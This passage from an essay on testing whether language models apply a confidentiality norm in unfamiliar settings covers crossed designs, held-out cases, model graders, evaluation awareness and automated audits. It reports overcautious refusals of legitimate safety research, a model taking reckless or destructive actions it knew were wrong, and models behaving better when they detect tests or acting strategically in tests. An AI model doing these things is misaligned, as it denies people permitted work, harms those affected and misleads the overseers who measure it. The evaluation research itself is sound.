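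Models also get worse at difficult tasks in general, so the permitted requests serve as a control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that under plain wording a model refuses 95, 90, 65 and 25 percent of the forbidden requests at the four steps, but correctly completes about 97 percent of the permitted ones at every step. The model can evidently still read the files and send a list, but the contract has less influence on its decision.

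### Ignorance, a missed norm or a missing skill

The decline could still have several causes. The model might not have learned that a printing firm needs a right to patient data. It might have learned this but not recall it during an errand, which would be a failure of norm activation. Or it might recall the norm but be unable to find the contract or work out that it has expired.

Three further tests help to separate these causes. Each should take place in a fresh conversation, because a question about confidentiality would remind the model of the norm:

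| Cause of the failure | Asked whether a firm without a contract may have the list | Given the task with the general rule stated | Told which file to check and what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the norm | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The norm isn't activated | Right | Right | Right |
| The model can't carry out the steps | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Stating the norm in the prompt separates a missing skill from the other two causes. It can't show whether the model didn't know the norm or knew it but failed to apply it, because stating the norm helps equally in both cases. Only asking the model about the norm directly can show which. The stated rule must also be general, such as "Share information about a patient's health only with people who have a right to it," because a rule that mentions the newsletter would give away the answer.

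A model might also fail when given the general rule but succeed when given exact instructions. It may not have realised that the rule applied to a mailing list, or it may have recognised the norm and still put the errand first. The second does happen, since Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal states indicate awareness that the actions are wrong.

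Any mention of patient data could also make a model more cautious in general. The refusal rate for permitted requests shows whether this has happened. In the invented results, with plain wording, the model refused 50 percent of the forbidden requests and 2 percent of the permitted ones, a difference of 48 points. If stating the rule raised these figures to 90 and 3 percent, the difference would be 87 points, and the model would be applying the rule. If it raised them to 90 and 45 percent, the difference would be 45 points. Patients would be safer, but the model would be no better at telling forbidden requests from permitted ones.

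Another control is to state a rule of the same length about something unrelated, such as the hospital's policy on colour printing. If that also made the model refuse more often, the effect would come from having any rule in the prompt.

### Keeping the test out of the training

A model trained on near-copies of a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was, may pass it without having learned anything that applies elsewhere. Developers usually guard against this with held-out testing, in which they keep some cases out of training and use them only for the test.

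If developers hold out requests at random, the test will contain new requests of familiar kinds, and a model could pass with a script for each kind. Holding out an entire kind, such as every case in which someone could infer an illness from travel records, is a much better test of whether the model follows the norm in unfamiliar settings. Even then, developers can gradually fit the model to the test without training on its contents, by repeatedly adjusting the training until the score improves. They therefore also need a final set that they use only once.

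Outsiders can write new cases after a model's release and keep them private. Suppose a model scored 95 percent on a public test and 70 percent on new cases meant to be equally hard. The model may have seen the public test during training, or the new cases may be harder. Testing an older model, trained before either set existed, would help distinguish these explanations. If the older model scores about the same on both sets, the new cases are probably not harder.

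Invented norms are also almost certain to be new to a model, but testing a rule about nonsense words is a poor substitute for testing confidentiality in an unfamiliar situation.

The crossed design should also make memorised answers easier to detect, because a model that had memorised "don't send the list" would still refuse when the researcher changed the contract so that the firm was entitled to the list.

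### Graders with the same blind spots

Researchers often use one model to grade another, because human graders are slow and expensive. Kilov, Guyot and Lazar's team describes using this method to test moral sensitivity as "having the students mark each other's homework." If the grading model misses the problem with the newsletter, it will pass a model that also missed it.

Such mistakes would be concentrated in the most important cell. Suppose a model wrongly sends the list in 50 of 100 plainly worded cases and the grader notices only 10 of these failures. The model would appear safe in 90 percent of those cases. The grader's overall agreement with people could still look good if it did well on the alarming requests. In Tennant and colleagues' experiment, the grading model gave exactly the same rating as people 86 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent between the people themselves.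 That is respectable, but an overall figure doesn't show which kinds of cases the disagreements came from.

The crossed design reduces the problem because the researcher decides in advance whether the firm has a right to the list. The grader then only has to check whether the model sent it, which a simple program can do by reading the log of tool calls. The grader still has to use judgement when the model does something in between, such as sending the addresses without the clinic's name. People should check a sample of these cases from each cell, including some that the grader approved.

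### When the test itself is the cue

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Tests have typical features, such as contrived plots and tidy files, and models have probably read many descriptions of tests, so a test is a familiar situation too. A model could have a script for behaving well in tests, pass every one, and still break the norm in ordinary use.

The model could also behave well in tests as a strategy, so that it can act differently later. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from simple fragility, where a model has learned conduct that happens to depend on features of tests. Behaviour within the tests looks the same in both cases. The script hypothesis concerns fragility, but the hospital would have reason to worry about either.

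Models often recognise tests without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked inside six open-weight models for a direction that distinguished test questions from real users' messages. At each model's best layer, the direction ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random real message at least 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet at least 94 percent of each model's replies to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which replies would. The test questions also differed from the real messages in topic and style, which may have helped the direction separate them, although the researchers derived it from closely matched pairs of prompts.

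Awareness of being tested seems to vary a great deal between models. In a version of Anthropic's misalignment test, the company Neo Research gave awareness scores of 60 percent to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39 percent to Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17 percent to DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than the company's earlier models.

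### How much awareness changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test. Bharadwaj describes a finding by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute that newer open-weight models mention tests more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. But a scenario that looks like a test may also involve more obvious wrongdoing, which would lead to more refusals even if the model didn't suspect a test.

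Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are more informative. One method is to add or remove sentences such as "this appears to be a test" in the model's written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which these edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which similar edits affected how often models took covert actions.

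The other method is to suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that suppressing features related to fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less and misbehave more. The effect was smaller in Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic as finding "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects on other tests.

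These results could overstate the effect of awareness, because suppressing the signal may weaken refusal directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues found this in the open model QwQ-32B (*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, 2026). They identified 5,000 neurons, the network's individual units, that behaved differently when the model wrote about being tested. Holding these neurons at their usual level nearly eliminated such remarks, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests.

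The missing remarks about tests accounted for only 4 to 10 percent of the fall in refusals, so the model may not have behaved worse mainly because it stopped suspecting a test. Refusals also fell in replies where the model would not have mentioned a test. About half of the fall came from the neurons' direct contribution to the refusal direction. When the researchers preserved that contribution, the model refused more often again but still did not mention tests. The rest of the fall might reflect a loss of unspoken awareness or some other side effect.

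So awareness of being tested probably makes some models behave better in some tests, but researchers have no standard correction to subtract from a safety score. They can at least measure it in each test. Aranguri proposes calculating how likely a model was to mention a test, even when it didn't. A more direct approach is to add signs of a test to the crossed design as another cue, so that every request appears once in a realistic office and once with an obvious sign of a test, such as a company called "Example Corp". If the contract affects the model's decision only in the second setting, the model's adherence to the norm depends on signs of a test.

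A harder problem is that making a scenario stranger, to get further from the training data, may also make it look more like a test. This need not always happen. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, which favours dull tasks like the newsletter over blackmail plots. It also found that this awareness disappeared, even in capable models, when researchers removed system prompt instructions asking the model to reflect on its own thinking.

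Models may also behave as they think the tester wants. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models trained to be more sycophantic seemed to get better at detecting signs of a test. If a model tries to please researchers who are looking for misconduct, a test could make it look worse than it is.

### Audits that write their own scenarios

Writing hundreds of matched cases by hand is slow, and developers increasingly use automated audits instead. Typically, one model invents a situation, plays the user and simulates the results of any tool calls, while another scores the conversation. Because the first model can respond to what the tested model does, it can explore situations that nobody planned.

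The UK government's AI Security Institute extended Petri, an open-source auditing tool, to test whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with legitimate safety research, which an audit that measured only sabotage would have missed. Both Claude models could also tell the tests from real use when asked.

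In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best results of any of its models on its automated behavioural audit. This is good evidence of improvement across many situations, but weaker evidence about situations that are unfamiliar to the model, because the auditor is also a language model and is likely to invent the kinds of misconduct that its training text describes. If the auditor has never connected newsletters with privacy, it won't write a scenario about a newsletter that exposes private information, however many conversations it runs.

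A sensible compromise is for people to choose the norm and the facts, and for a model to write the variations. Kilov and Guyot's team took a similar approach to its moral cases, using GPT-5.4 to write 4,532 short stories to a plan that covered different moral concerns in personal, professional and wider social settings. The team rejected 318 using a word-based scoring method, then selected a balanced set of 1,000. For the hospital, the plan would specify the contract, the wording and the format of each request, and an expert in medical privacy would check a sample to make sure the facts differed as intended.

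### Results for and against the script hypothesis

The script hypothesis predicts that the model would refuse the forbidden requests and complete the permitted ones in familiar settings. As the format or subject became less familiar, the contract would affect its responses to plainly worded requests less and less, even though the model could still do the work and still say, in a separate chat, that the firm needed a right to the list. Alarming words would bring the refusals back, including refusals of permitted requests. Stating the general rule would lead the model to distinguish forbidden requests from permitted ones again. The case for the hypothesis would be stronger still if developers added a few varied examples to the training and the decline then began further from the familiar settings.

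If compliance fell only when the model used tool calls, that would support a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which the norm depends on the chat format but extends to new subjects. Some results would support neither side. A model that refused every unfamiliar request would protect the list without showing that it had recognised a norm. A model that wrote "this would breach confidentiality" and then sent the list would have recognised the norm but not followed it.

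The hypothesis would be hard to defend if the contract affected the model's behavior as much in the least familiar settings as in ordinary chat. The model would send the list when the firm had a right to it and withhold it otherwise, whether the email was alarming or dull and whether a person or a program made the request. It would do this without a reminder of the rule, in private cases of kinds that its developers had held out of training, and equally well with and without signs that it was being tested.
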